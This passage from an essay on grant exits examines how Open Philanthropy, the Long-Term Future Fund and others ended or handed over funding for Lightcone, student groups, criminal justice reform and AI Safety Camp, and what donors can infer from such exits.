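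At $35 million a quarter, the project would distribute about four times as much each year as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in its 2025 round. It is unclear from the description who supplies the money or whether donors have already committed it. The money would go to other organizations, so it doesn't show whether Lightcone's own finances are secure. But Lightcone is again working on funding systems, which Open Philanthropy declined to support in 2023.

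### What public fundraising cost, and what it gained

Public fundraising took a lot of work for Lightcone, which had a core team of seven in late 2024. Its December 2025 appeal alone was almost 15,000 words long. Lightcone had also gone from receiving two-year grants to being unsure each winter whether it could stay open, which makes it hard to promise jobs or book events far ahead. Habryka largely stopped working on Lightspeed Grants after the partial exit, and he said a lack of money had also limited Lightcone's work on funding systems in 2025.

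Making its case in public also exposed Lightcone to criticism. One person who read the podcast transcript called it a "self-indulgent whinge" and said it explained well enough why the funders had lost interest. Lightcone's 2025 appeal quoted a critic who recommended against donating, partly because they thought running LessWrong should cost far less than Lightcone spends. A private grant application would have drawn less criticism, but the public discussion probably left donors better informed.

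The 2024 appeal also prompted Rose to write publicly about Lightcone. Open Philanthropy never gave donors to CFAR and the Center for AI Safety such a frank account after its exit grants. Rose praised parts of Lightcone's work and questioned others, which made his comment more useful than a formal statement that the exit did not reflect on the grantee.

Lightcone also became freer to choose its projects. In 2025 it built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, and worked on the launch of MIRI's book. It also spent about a week making a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party. Habryka believed that Good Ventures would rarely fund broad public communication about AI unless it closely matched Open Philanthropy's goals. If so, Lightcone might have had to turn down some of this work to keep its grants, but nobody has said that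 Open Philanthropy would have objected to these projects.

Lighthaven's income probably contributes more to Lightcone's independence than the appeals do. The venue earned $3.2 million in 2025 and cost $3.6 million, including that year's interest, leaving a shortfall half the size of 2024's. If the venue breaks even, Lightcone will need donations only for LessWrong and its other projects, which cost about $1.7 million in 2025.

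Lightcone still depends heavily on Tallinn, though. He helped pay for its FTX settlement and provides most of the money that its last large institutional funder gives away. No one has reported that he tried to influence its projects. But if he stopped giving, Lightcone would have to turn to individual donors again, and it had no large reserve when it last did so.

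## Passing grantees to another grantmaker: university groups and criminal justice reform

Between 2021 and 2025, Open Philanthropy passed three sets of grantees to other grantmakers. Its criminal justice staff left to run their own fund, the Centre for Effective Altruism took over effective altruism student groups, and a young nonprofit called Kairos took over most AI safety student groups. Unlike an exit grant, a handover gives grantees somewhere to apply next. But Open Philanthropy also funded all three successors, so grantees could still depend on its money after the handover.

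### Student groups go back to the Centre for Effective Altruism

Student groups spend money on expenses such as posters, food and retreats, and some have also paid their organizers. The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the main funding program until 2022, when Open Philanthropy replaced it with a fellowship for organizers. The EA Infrastructure Fund later announced in *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* that it would immediately stop accepting most university applications, and it referred organizers to the new fellowship and two other programs.

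About two years later, Open Philanthropy (2024) directed the effective altruism groups back to the Centre for funding. It said it would stop accepting their applications after December 31, 2024, and was unlikely to fund them past the summer of 2025. The post mentions Good Ventures' June 2024 announcement, so organizers had at most about six months' notice of the deadline. Norris recommends a year or two, but these groups needed less time because another funder was ready to take their applications.

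Open Philanthropy explained that funding student groups well takes a lot of energy. The Centre already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew the groups better. Good Ventures' wish to focus on fewer things had influenced the decision only indirectly, and the donors were not leaving this area. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its opinion of student groups had not changed.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates to work part-time running student groups of any kind. Its website had listed their pay as about $21 to $27 an hour in the United States. It thought the stipends were useful, but student groups in other fields rarely pay their organizers, and it didn't want students who were already explaining unconventional ideas to have to defend their pay as well. In January 2025 it corrected the announcement to say that it would keep paying graduate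 students who organized groups outside effective altruism.

Commenters objected more to losing the stipends than to changing funders. One organizer worried that students with loans, fees or high living costs could no longer afford to do the work. Another reader suggested keeping stipends for students in financial need and capping them at normal campus wages. That would have kept stipends for the poorest organizers and made the pay easier to defend, but it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy considered it.

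Oliver Habryka of Lightcone objected to the reasoning. He thought organizers would now have to tell students that paying organizers was cost-effective but that their funder had stopped because it looked strange, which is an awkward introduction to a movement about cost-effectiveness. Someone replied that student groups exist mainly to attract newcomers, so anything that puts newcomers off makes a group less effective. The reply is partly persuasive, but a group also attracts fewer people if its best organizer has to quit for a paid job.

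### AI safety groups go to Kairos

In 2025, Open Philanthropy closed the rest of its university program on the day it announced the closure, and passed most AI safety groups to Kairos. It had previously seen no clear candidate to take them on. It again said that it still valued the groups and that the new funder would support them more actively.

Organizers had no notice, but they could apply to Kairos immediately. Kairos promised that its Pathfinder program would offer similar amounts of money, under a roughly similar standard, along with mentorship. A new group would receive $500 to start, then more under a budget that its organizers drew up with a mentor. Groups without their own legal entity would get a spending card instead of a payment to an organizer's bank account, which would simplify the organizer's taxes. Kairos had not yet decided how to pay graduate students' stipends, and said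 only that "select" students might receive one.

When someone asked in 2024 what would happen to university clubs for forecasting, biosecurity or rationality, the Centre's staff had no definite answer and referred the person to Open Philanthropy. The following year Open Philanthropy closed its program, and Kairos accepted only groups focused on AI safety or policy. Neither announcement named a funder for clubs on other subjects. There were probably few such clubs, since AI safety groups received the vast majority of the money that didn't go to effective altruism groups.

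Even groups with a clear new funder had to deal with its administrative problems. The Centre for Effective Altruism warned in *Important announcement for groups* (2025) that it could not pay out funding in June or July 2025, just as Open Philanthropy's support for effective altruism groups was ending. Staff could still approve applications, and they expected the pause to affect mostly universities with semesters starting around then, including some in Australia, South Africa and India.

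### The money behind Kairos

Kairos still depends heavily on the original funder. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records $886,285 for Kairos's work with AI safety groups, and Good Ventures lists another $195,000 for general support. In 2026, Kairos announced that it had raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Few other funders could replace that $25 million a year, which is almost three-quarters of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

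Much of this money will go to other programs, including research mentorship, workshops and an incubator for new projects. Kairos didn't say how much it would spend on student groups, or what share of its total income came from Coefficient. But it thanked Coefficient's staff for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its plans. Coefficient has stopped assessing individual student groups but still has considerable influence over the organization that does, so it is hard to say that it has left this work.

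Kairos reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. Some of these organizers presumably ran groups that Open Philanthropy used to fund directly. Without knowing how many groups Open Philanthropy handed over, we can't tell how much of the increase came from them.

Another new grantmaker will also be distributing Coefficient's money. According to *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* (2026), EA Funds is due to take over a related program from the Centre for Effective Altruism, but will keep the money Coefficient gave for it separate. A decision by Coefficient could reduce what the Centre, Kairos and EA Funds all have to give, though an organizer might count them as three separate funders.

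### A numerical reason for leaving criminal justice reform

Open Philanthropy's criminal justice program tried to reduce the number of people in American prisons and jails. Chloe Cockburn led it from 2015, with a budget of about $25 million a year in its later years. In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) announced that she and a colleague would continue the work at a new organization, Just Impact, and that Open Philanthropy would provide about $50 million over three and a half years. The grant page, updated in May 2024, lists $52 million, or nearly $15 million a year, which is about 60 percent of the program's former budget.

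Robinson and Berger praised the team but wrote that Open Philanthropy could do more good per dollar through charities in poor countries. Open Philanthropy published the calculations behind this claim in 2019, in *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*.

Open Philanthropy compared grants to help Americans with donations to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. The average American had about $34,000 a year, while GiveDirectly's recipients lived on about $290. A funder with $34,000 could therefore double one American's income for a year or, after overhead, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients. Open Philanthropy assumed that doubling anyone's income does them the same amount of good, so a grant to help Americans had to produce at least $100 in benefits for each dollar spent. Staff called this standard the "100x bar".

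Open Philanthropy valued avoiding a year in prison at $50,000, according to its formula as quoted in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (Sempere, 2022). After discounts for uncertainty and for credit due to others, a criminal justice grant had to prevent one year in prison for every $500 spent, so a $1 million grant would need to prevent 2,000 prison years.

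By 2019, GiveWell had found unfunded opportunities at charities it thought were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective as giving cash. Open Philanthropy concluded that the bar should be closer to 1,000x. To meet that bar, the same $1 million grant would need to prevent 20,000 years in prison.

Staff looked at 33 large grants, worth $73 million, whose investigators had estimated the benefits in advance. The grants covered scientific research and several areas of American policy, including criminal justice. All 33 cleared the old bar, but only eight cleared the new one, and one malaria research grant made up more than half of the money in those eight. Staff also suspected that the estimates were too high, because program officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend.

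The case for leaving was weaker than that count suggests. The average of the 33 estimates, weighted by size, was slightly above 1,000x, and under hits-based giving that average might be all that matters. Open Philanthropy called its estimates extremely rough and planned no rapid changes. The clearest figure for criminal justice comes from Sempere's account of a 2020 interview, in which Cockburn said Open Philanthropy thought the work was about a quarter as valuable as giving to GiveWell's top charities, though she rated it higher herself.

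Unlike Open Philanthropy's exit notices for CFAR and the Center for AI Safety, the published calculation lets other donors judge whether the funder's reasoning applies to them. Donors who give only within the United States, or who reject the assumption about doubling incomes, can see that the comparison with malaria charities doesn't. Robinson and Berger encouraged this reading when they called the team "a strong bet" for donors interested in American criminal justice.

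### Whether Open Philanthropy should have left sooner

Sempere argues that Open Philanthropy could have realized earlier that criminal justice reform was unpromising. He measured the benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in good health. After commenters corrected his method of averaging, he estimated that broad reform cost about $8,160 per QALY, compared with $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation. But his range for broad reform was $1,300 to $290,000, and he left out the effects on crime and what prisons cost taxpayers. He estimated $837 per QALY for one of the best projects, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York, which was not far from his $690 for GiveDirectly.

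Another critic thought QALYs were the wrong measure, because Open Philanthropy was building a movement that might make later reforms cheaper. That could be true, but it would be hard to show that such a program had failed.

Sempere also noticed that large criminal justice grants increased after the 2019 post. Open Philanthropy replied that the program's budget had stayed level, and that its website recorded the full amount of each multi-year grant in the first year. Sempere still wondered why Open Philanthropy had made so many long grants at that time. Those grantees had money for two or three years while their funder was reconsidering the field.

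The seed grant can look expensive by Open Philanthropy's standards. If criminal justice work did a quarter as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities, $50 million for Just Impact would do as much good as $12.5 million for those charities. To make up the difference, Just Impact would have to attract $150 million from donors who would otherwise have done no good with it.

### How Just Impact has fared

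Just Impact launched with $39 million in commitments from five other donors, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board, Open Philanthropy Is Spinning Its Criminal Justice* (2021). The seed grant brought the total to $89 million. Over three and a half years, that would come to about $25 million a year, almost exactly the program's old budget, but the article doesn't say how long the five commitments were meant to last.

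This was a good start, but $30 million of the $39 million came from one anonymous donor, so that donor and one other source supplied 90 percent of the total. Some of the money may not have been new to the field. Cockburn had been advising other donors for years, and Inside Philanthropy reported that her team had given or advised on more than $250 million, almost twice what Open Philanthropy said it had spent.

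No later fundraising total has turned up. InfluenceWatch, a partisan watchdog site, says Just Impact's fund has advised on over $250 million in grants, but this is probably the same figure from before the launch. An undated biography, NCFP's *Chloe Cockburn*, mentions only Open Philanthropy's $50 million. Small donors were unlikely to fill a gap, since a reply under Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* said giving to Just Impact made sense for donations of about $25,000 or more.

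It was also a bad time to look for donors. Wolfe (2024), in *Funding for Criminal Justice Reform*, reports that foundations' commitments to the field fell from $682 million in 2020 to $341 million in 2021. Some of her figures are unreliable. For instance, they show nothing from the MacArthur Foundation in 2021, when MacArthur says it gave $49 million. But every criminal justice leader she consulted agreed that funding had fallen. MacArthur's program was due to end in 2025, the year Just Impact's seed money was supposed to run out. Robinson and Berger had said Open Philanthropy might continue its support, but it is unclear whether it did.

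### What a handover preserves and what it can hide

The new grantmakers probably knew their grantees at least as well as Open Philanthropy had. Cockburn's team had chosen the criminal justice grantees, and the Centre and Kairos were already mentoring student organizers. This is an advantage over sending a grantee to look for new donors, who would first have to learn what it does.

A handover can also obscure a cut in the funder's support. Cockburn told Inside Philanthropy that the spin-out came partly from Open Philanthropy's confidence in her team. Robinson and Berger had said much the same, but the article left out their other reason, that the money could do more good elsewhere. A grantee who read only the article might have thought Open Philanthropy was expanding its commitment, when it was cutting its annual support by about 40 percent and might end it after the seed grant.

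The student groups are still being funded, but an AI safety group that Kairos rejects can no longer apply to Open Philanthropy's fellowship instead. If Coefficient doesn't renew its grant to Kairos, that one decision could end support for more than 100 organizers. Kairos could give them some warning by telling them what share of Pathfinder's budget comes from Coefficient and when that money runs out.

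## Performance reasons and strategy reasons for ending a grant

In the twelve exits listed in the table, funders rarely said publicly that a grantee's work had fallen short. They gave a strategy reason, meaning one about their own plans, for six exits and no public reason for five. The exception is AI Safety Camp, an online training program that lost the support of the Long-Term Future Fund. One of the fund's managers criticized the camp's recent plans in a comment thread after a reader asked whether anyone had written the case against it.

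| Exit | Public reason | What the funder said about quality |
|---|---|---|
| MacArthur: nuclear security | No path to its goal by the deadline | Praised the grantees |
| Open Philanthropy: Future of Research | Less attention to science policy than planned | Couldn't evaluate the work properly |
| Open Philanthropy: criminal justice reform | More good per dollar elsewhere | Praised the team |
| Open Philanthropy: student groups | Other grantmakers knew the groups better | Still valued the groups |
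| Good Ventures: several sub-causes | Limited time and conviction | Exit did not reflect on the work |
| Long-Term Future Fund: its own closure | Managers' other plans, new funders, legal trouble | No criticism |
| Open Philanthropy: CFAR, CAIS and FAI | None | Nothing at the time of exit |
| Open Philanthropy: MIRI (exit unconfirmed) | None | Nothing after 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy: part of Lightcone's work | None | Nothing at the time of exit |
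| Long-Term Future Fund: AI Safety Camp | Weaker project leaders and research directions | Criticized recent plans, praised earlier camps |

The twelve exits counted here all left a public record, so they can't show how often funders leave for each reason. Performance probably mattered in more than one of them. Open Philanthropy practiced hits-based giving, so some of its five unexplained exits probably followed disappointing work, though an outsider can't tell which ones.

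### Why the two kinds of reason blur

One way to distinguish performance reasons from strategy reasons is to ask whether the funder would have paid a better group to do the same work. If so, the grant ended because of the grantee's performance. If the funder no longer wanted the work from anyone, the reason was strategic. By that test, Open Philanthropy's exit from criminal justice reform was fairly clearly strategic.

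Performance reasons and strategy reasons are harder to tell apart when a funder judges a research agenda by the results of the people pursuing it. Suppose a funder pays three groups to try the same approach to AI safety, and after four years none of them has produced much. The approach may not work, or the funder may have picked three weak groups, and the groups' results are most of its evidence for either explanation. If the funder lowers its rating of the approach and leaves, it can truthfully say that its strategy changed, even though it would have stayed if the groups had done better.

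Performance reasons and strategy reasons are hardest to separate when one organization does most of the work on a research agenda. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI covered both the quality of the papers and whether such research could reduce the risk from AI. A funder that ended support after such a review would have had both kinds of reason, and probably couldn't have said how much each one mattered.

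Raising the bar for funding also combines performance and strategy reasons, as when Open Philanthropy raised its bar after FTX collapsed. A group that fell below the new bar did so partly because the funder's circumstances had changed and partly because the funder ranked its work below that of other groups.

### AI Safety Camp's loss of support

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2017, puts newcomers into small teams that work part-time on a project for about three months. By late 2023 it had run eight editions with 251 participants, and its organizers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, had moved to a format in which "research leads" proposed projects and recruited their own teams. Many of these leads were not established researchers.

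The camp's money problems had several causes. The organizers wrote in their December 2023 appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, that some of their earlier grants had come from FTX money and that they had set aside $255,000 in case of clawback claims. In June 2023 they had frozen a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. They had $99,000 left from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but could spend it only on stipends, so they ran the ninth edition as volunteers.

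In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (January 24, 2024), Remmelt and Linsefors wrote that they couldn't afford to volunteer again. They needed $28,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund for even a minimal tenth edition of the camp, and had $7,000 in offers there. A private donor had given another €5,000.

Thomas Kwa, a reader, replied that there was a better than 30 percent chance that funders had "some good reason" to decline. He pointed out that MATS, a selective program that pairs trainees with established researchers, had become more prestigious. He found only two papers from the camp's projects since 2022, neither at a top conference. He also doubted that Ellen could recognize good research, because Ellen had shared theoretical posts about the limits of controlling AI that Kwa considered almost certainly worthless. Ellen conceded that he should have refined those posts but thought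 readers were dismissing the argument too quickly.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, then explained why he had recommended against funding the camp. He had looked at the research leads and teams for an upcoming edition, which he thought was the 2023 one, and "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He considered paying only for the teams he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but the newer research leads seemed so much worse to him that he didn't want to rely on the camp's past results.

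The evaluator gave both performance and strategy reasons. A decline in the quality of research leads is about performance, while a lack of excitement about research directions depends partly on the funder's own view of which research is useful. He had also told the organizers that he wasn't very interested in projects to restrict AI development, which Ellen oversaw. Better research leads might not have changed his mind about those projects.

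### The evidence about alumni

AI Safety Camp's organizers had commissioned a research group to find out what happened to its alumni. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, tracked 101 participants from the fourth to sixth editions. Since the camp, 21 had published on AI or AI safety for the first time. After setting aside those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, Holton and Yagudin judged that eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

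From this they estimated that 5 to 10 percent of participants became AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 each. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund's own training grants averaged $53,000 for a year, and some of those recipients would presumably have entered the field anyway.

The estimate is uncertain because it relies on a survey that 24 people answered, four of whom called the camp pivotal. If nobody who didn't answer became a researcher because of the camp, the rate falls to 1.6 percent of participants. At the budgets Holton and Yagudin assumed, $60,000 to $300,000 a year for 100 participants, each new researcher would then cost about $37,000 to $187,000. The directors of the research group were alumni of the camp, and the camp's organizers commented on a draft of the study. The study didn't measure the quality of participants' research.

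Kwa thought quality was the main issue because, if a few researchers do most of the valuable work, the number of new researchers matters less than what the best of them produce. Linsefors agreed that quality was important and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was unsure how many would have succeeded without it. She argued that no selective program catches everyone worth training, so a cheap program with a lower bar can reach people the others miss.

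Several alumni defended the camp. Lucius Bushnaq, the private donor, thought there was a good chance he would never have entered the field without it. He had since become a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization where the camp's organizers counted six alumni, including both co-founders. Marius Hobbhahn considered the camp less effective than MATS but about 50 times cheaper, which Linsefors took to mean per participant. Peter Barnett thought it was worth running even if one were 80 percent sure that only top talent matters, although he worried that some of the advocacy projects could make the field look careless. People who liked the camp were more likely to speak up, and Linsefors mentioned a recent participant who regretted joining.

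Differences in dates explain much of the disagreement. Holton and Yagudin chose the fourth to sixth editions, the last of which ended in 2022, because enough time had passed to see what participants did next. Habryka was worried about the camps after 2021. The alumni could be right about the camps they attended, and Habryka could be right that later ones were worse. The results of training take years to appear, so a funder has to either wait and judge an old version of the program or decide based only on the plans.

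At least one later project did well with funders. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, a policy project from the eighth edition, held in 2023, later received $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had declined to fund the camp itself. This suggests that a camp with mostly unpromising projects can still be worth its cost. It is also consistent with Habryka's assessment, since he had liked a small fraction of the teams.

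AI Safety Camp reported that its tenth edition went ahead with stipends only for people in low-income countries. *AI Safety Camp 11* announced the eleventh for January to April 2026. In early 2026, the camp was seeking $126,000 for the basic costs of a twelfth edition, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund was matching donations. No announcement has turned up about whether that edition will go ahead.

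Habryka's objection had meanwhile become more personal. During the fundraiser for the camp's eleventh edition, he wrote that his main reason for not supporting it was now Ellen, whose arguments about AI he found incomprehensible. Ellen asked for specifics and objected to people judging him before engaging with his views. Linsefors said she would not have rejected any of the projects Ellen had accepted so far. The camp could have answered criticism of its projects by finding better ones, but it could do little about this objection short of replacing the person who had kept it going.

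### What other donors infer from an exit

Kwa's 30 percent was a guess about how much a refusal reveals about quality. The answer depends on how the funder decided whom to drop. Suppose a funder has 100 grantees, of which 30 are weak and 70 are sound. It drops 60 percent of the weak ones, or 18, and 10 percent of the sound ones, or 7. The probability that a dropped grantee is weak is then:

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 72%

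If the funder instead leaves a whole line of work regardless of quality, 30 percent of the dropped grantees are weak, the same share as before. Other donors therefore learn nothing about any grantee's quality from the exit.

This is why donors read a single exit as bad news, especially if the funder keeps supporting similar groups. Only 12 of the 75 groups it keeps (16 percent) are weak. A donor would sensibly prefer a kept group to a dropped one, even though 7 of the 25 dropped groups are sound.

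A less perceptive funder's decisions deserve less weight. If it drops 40 percent of weak grantees and 20 percent of sound ones, a dropped grantee has only a 46 percent chance of being weak. Bushnaq made a similar argument about AI Safety Camp. The competence of AI safety funders hadn't impressed him, so he didn't think a refusal was strong evidence against a project. Someone who had made the opposite decision about the camp agreed with him about this.

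Donors can also count one opinion twice. If two funders judge independently, each as accurately as in the first example, a grantee that both drop has a 94 percent chance of being weak. If both rely on the same evaluator, the chance stays at 72 percent. AI Safety Camp's organizers wrote that one person had evaluated them for both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor who didn't know this could easily have mistaken the camp's trouble with both funders for two separate judgments.

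An applicant may appear to have failed with several funders when those funders all relied on the same skeptical evaluator. This could become more common with Lightcone Commons, where each funder chooses which evaluators to rely on and how much. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz among the funders.

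### What a vague notice does

Suppose the first funder drops 25 grantees after judging them individually, and 18 of them are weak. It also closes a line of work with 50 other grantees, 15 of them weak, and tells all 75 that its priorities have changed. A donor who can't tell the two kinds of exit apart should estimate a 44 percent chance that any one of the 75 is weak, since 33 of them are.

With a clear explanation, donors would have put the figure at 30 percent for the groups in the closed line. The vague notice makes the 35 sound groups there look worse than they should, while the groups dropped for weak work look better. It also helps the seven sound groups that the funder misjudged, but in this example it hurts five times as many sound groups as it helps.

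A grantee dropped for a clear strategy reason may still be more likely than average to be weak. The 30 percent figure holds only if quality had nothing to do with which line the funder left. Suppose the funder had two lines of equal size, with 40 percent weak grantees in one and 20 percent in the other, and left the first because its results were disappointing. A dropped grantee would then have a 40 percent chance of being weak. That is much lower than 72 percent, but higher than the 30 percent a funder would imply by saying that only its strategy had changed.

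### When to believe a funder's assurance

Funders often say that an exit does not reflect on the grantee's work. If a funder says this to every grantee it drops, donors learn nothing from it, and they would still see a 72 percent chance that a group dropped on its own is weak. The assurance is more informative if donors can check the facts behind it, or if the funder would not have given it to a weak group.

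The closure of a whole program is the easiest thing to check. Anyone could see that MacArthur had left nuclear security and that the Long-Term Future Fund had closed. Good Ventures' 2024 assurance was harder to check because the funder kept its list of areas private.

Selective help is also a fairly convincing signal to other funders. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund said they might pass a promising application to the successor fund even if they had decided not to fund it themselves, provided the applicant had agreed to sharing. They promised to tell applicants directly when they did this. Because the managers would choose which applications to pass on, the new fund would learn something from the choice, but a group they don't recommend may look worse to anyone who knows about the practice.

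Specific comments that mix praise with criticism are more believable than general praise. For example, donors had more reason to trust Eli Rose's praise of Lightcone's forums because he also included his doubts. A final grant can also back up a funder's assurance, as Open Philanthropy's seed grant to its departing criminal justice team did. The grant is weaker evidence if the funder gives one to nearly every group it stops funding.

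### What a funder owes the grantee

If a funder ends a grant because the work fell short, it should explain what was wrong and what standard it used, ideally before making a final decision, so that the grantee can correct errors in the assessment or fix the problem. The funder can't honestly recommend the group to other donors as a strong candidate, but it could suggest funders with different views. If only the funder's plans changed, the grantee has less use for criticism of its work. It needs notice, introductions and a statement it can show to other donors. When the reasons are mixed, the grantee needs both the explanation and the practical help, though the funder may be tempted to give only the more comfortable reason.

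AI Safety Camp's organizers wanted criticism. Before Habryka's public comment, they could tell donors only that their evaluator had been too busy and guessed he wasn't very interested in most of the projects. Ellen called the longer explanation useful and thanked Habryka for his openness, even though the explanation was unfavorable and public. It gave the camp something specific to answer. The wider discussion also helped. One reader who first found Kwa's criticisms helpful later found the replies more helpful.

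But they did not necessarily want to follow a funder's advice. When someone suggested that donors wanted the program restructured, Linsefors replied that most such suggestions were speculation. She wanted evidence that the changes would make a difference, and invited funders to get in touch. Ellen had heard that another organization had to choose research topics Open Philanthropy's staff liked to get its funding, and said he and Linsefors were not prepared to do that. They seem to have wanted to know what would change a funder's mind so they could decide whether to do it.

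Open Philanthropy gave no explanation, so people had to guess why it had not funded the camp. Ellen suggested it was because the camp didn't fit any of its grant programs, or because he had criticized Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies. Someone else later claimed that Open Philanthropy couldn't risk the political damage of funding a camp whose leader took such public stances. The head of the responsible team at Open Philanthropy replied that the leadership's involvement in protests had played no part in the decision, and the writer promised to correct the text. The two-paragraph correction still didn't give the real reason.

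Criticism can also do harm. According to Linsefors, the Long-Term Future Fund agreed in 2021 to pay a colleague's salary at another project but not hers, because the committee didn't like her personally. She left AI safety for a year and later wrote that she was still unwilling to write grant applications. Specific feedback about her work might have been easier to accept, but any refusal might have hurt as much.

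As a grantee, Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had turned down most of Lightcone's projects without asking what they would cost, so he evidently wanted a chance to respond before the decision. As a funder, he gave his full reasons for refusing the camp only after its public appeal. He may not have had time to give them earlier, and a fund that makes hundreds of small grants can't write a detailed assessment for every applicant. It could write one for each group it has funded before, since these groups are more likely to have made plans that depend on a renewal.

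Feedback alone would not have covered the camp's frozen salaries. Whether a funder lost confidence in an organization or changed its own plans matters less for notice and final funding than for feedback and introductions, because staff need about the same time to find other work in either case.

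## Why it is costly for a funder to admit that a bet failed

In 2016, Open Philanthropy told the public to expect many of its grants to fail, but it did not say that a grant had failed in any of the exits described so far. This is odd for a funder that practices hits-based giving, because people who expect most projects to fail should not think much less of a funder for naming one. The main drawbacks of admitting a failure seem to be what an explanation reveals about the funder's judgment and the harm it does to other people.

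### How little one failure proves

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, compared hits-based giving to venture capital. In his example, a $1 million grant with a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much, on average, as one certain to prevent 500. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to support work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. Karnofsky's examples of past hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

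He also warned that the best bets would often look bad to outsiders, because they would lack strong evidence and go against expert opinion. If so, outsiders can't judge such a funder well until they see how its grants turned out, so it matters whether the funder reports those results.

Suppose better funders succeed with 10 percent of their bets and weaker funders with 3 percent. These rates are illustrative, since Karnofsky didn't predict a success rate for all of Open Philanthropy's grants.

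| What a donor sees | Chance with the better funder | Chance with the weaker funder | Odds in favor of "weaker" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet, which fails | 90% | 97% | 1.08 to 1 |
| Five bets, all failures | 59% | 86% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Twenty bets, all failures | 12% | 54% | 4.5 to 1 |

A donor who initially thought the two kinds equally likely would put the chance of the weaker kind at 52 percent after one failure and 82 percent after twenty in a row. A single success would shift the odds by 3.3 to 1 toward the stronger kind, enough to cancel about 16 failures. On these numbers, a funder with one clear success could admit to a dozen failures and the donor would still think it more likely to be the stronger kind.

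But the calculation treats all failures alike, while an honest account of a failure usually reveals whether someone should have seen it coming. Suppose the better funder could have foreseen 10 percent of its failures and the weaker one 40 percent. One foreseeable failure is then evidence, by about 4.3 to 1, that a funder is the weaker one, which is nearly as strong as the evidence from twenty unexplained failures. A funder can safely say that some of its bets failed, but it risks much more by giving the details that would help others, namely which bets failed and why.

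A program officer who has made five such bets will have no success to show 59 percent of the time, even if they are as good as the better funder. That is harder on them than on their employer, which can point to the rest of its grants.

### The people an admission would affect

Unlike a funder, a grantee has no portfolio to offset a failure, and other donors tend to read even an unexplained exit as bad news. According to *Economic empowerment grant*, the charity evaluator GiveWell early on sent applicants drafts of their reviews to check, but the objections to its poor ratings were still louder and more consistent than before. On its public list of mistakes, GiveWell writes that readers often mistook its tentative doubts for confident negative judgments, which caused needless public relations problems for the charities.

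A funder also needs people to speak to it frankly. In 2007 Karnofsky called large foundations arrogant for keeping their reasoning confidential. Ten years later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, he wrote that he could hardly think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had changed Open Philanthropy's views. He said the useful criticism came from a small number of well-informed people who had some relationship with the organization, and he worried that careless public writing would damage those relationships. In AI safety, many of those people are grantees or work alongside grantees. If a researcher tells a program officer that a colleague's project is making no progress, and later recognizes the remark in a published account of the failure, the researcher may not be so frank again.

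Friendships between funders and grantees make it harder to admit that a bet failed. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he lived with people who shared his interests, and that refusing advice from friends would mean losing some of the best ideas. He promised to disclose such ties to decision-makers and to look for opposing views. Taking advice from friends is a reasonable way to find unusual projects, but staff who do so may later have to write that a friend's project failed.

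Karnofsky had also come to value a good reputation more, because it helped with hiring and with access to experts. He thought many people looked for things to quote in bad faith, and that many others never corrected the impression such quotes gave them. Moskovitz had a similar fear and called extra information "attack surface". But Karnofsky said he didn't mind accurate criticism and would consider any resulting loss of reputation deserved. By that standard, he had reason to word an admission of real failure carefully but little reason to hide the failure.

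By admitting that a grant had failed, Open Philanthropy would also have been admitting that it gave its donor, Good Ventures, bad advice. By 2024, Moskovitz was already saying that he didn't fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgment. If Coefficient Giving published its failures and competing advisers didn't, a new client might choose a competitor.

One reader of Karnofsky's essay pointed out that he had mostly weighed the pros and cons for Open Philanthropy. As a funder becomes more expert, the reader argued, it gains less from publishing while everyone else gains more. This may best explain why funders stay silent about failed bets. Disclosing a mistake could help other funders avoid it, but the funder that made it would face nearly all the downsides of disclosure.

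Open Philanthropy tried to reduce the harm by letting grantees review what it wrote about them. Karnofsky called showing a draft to the people it discusses unquestionably good practice. He told them when he planned to publish and that they had no editorial control, and he found that sharing drafts made criticism easier because the drafts became more accurate. This works only if the funder is willing to publish even when a grantee objects. GiveWell never published many of its charity reviews from 2017 to 2019, partly because it didn't have permission from the organizations it had spoken to.

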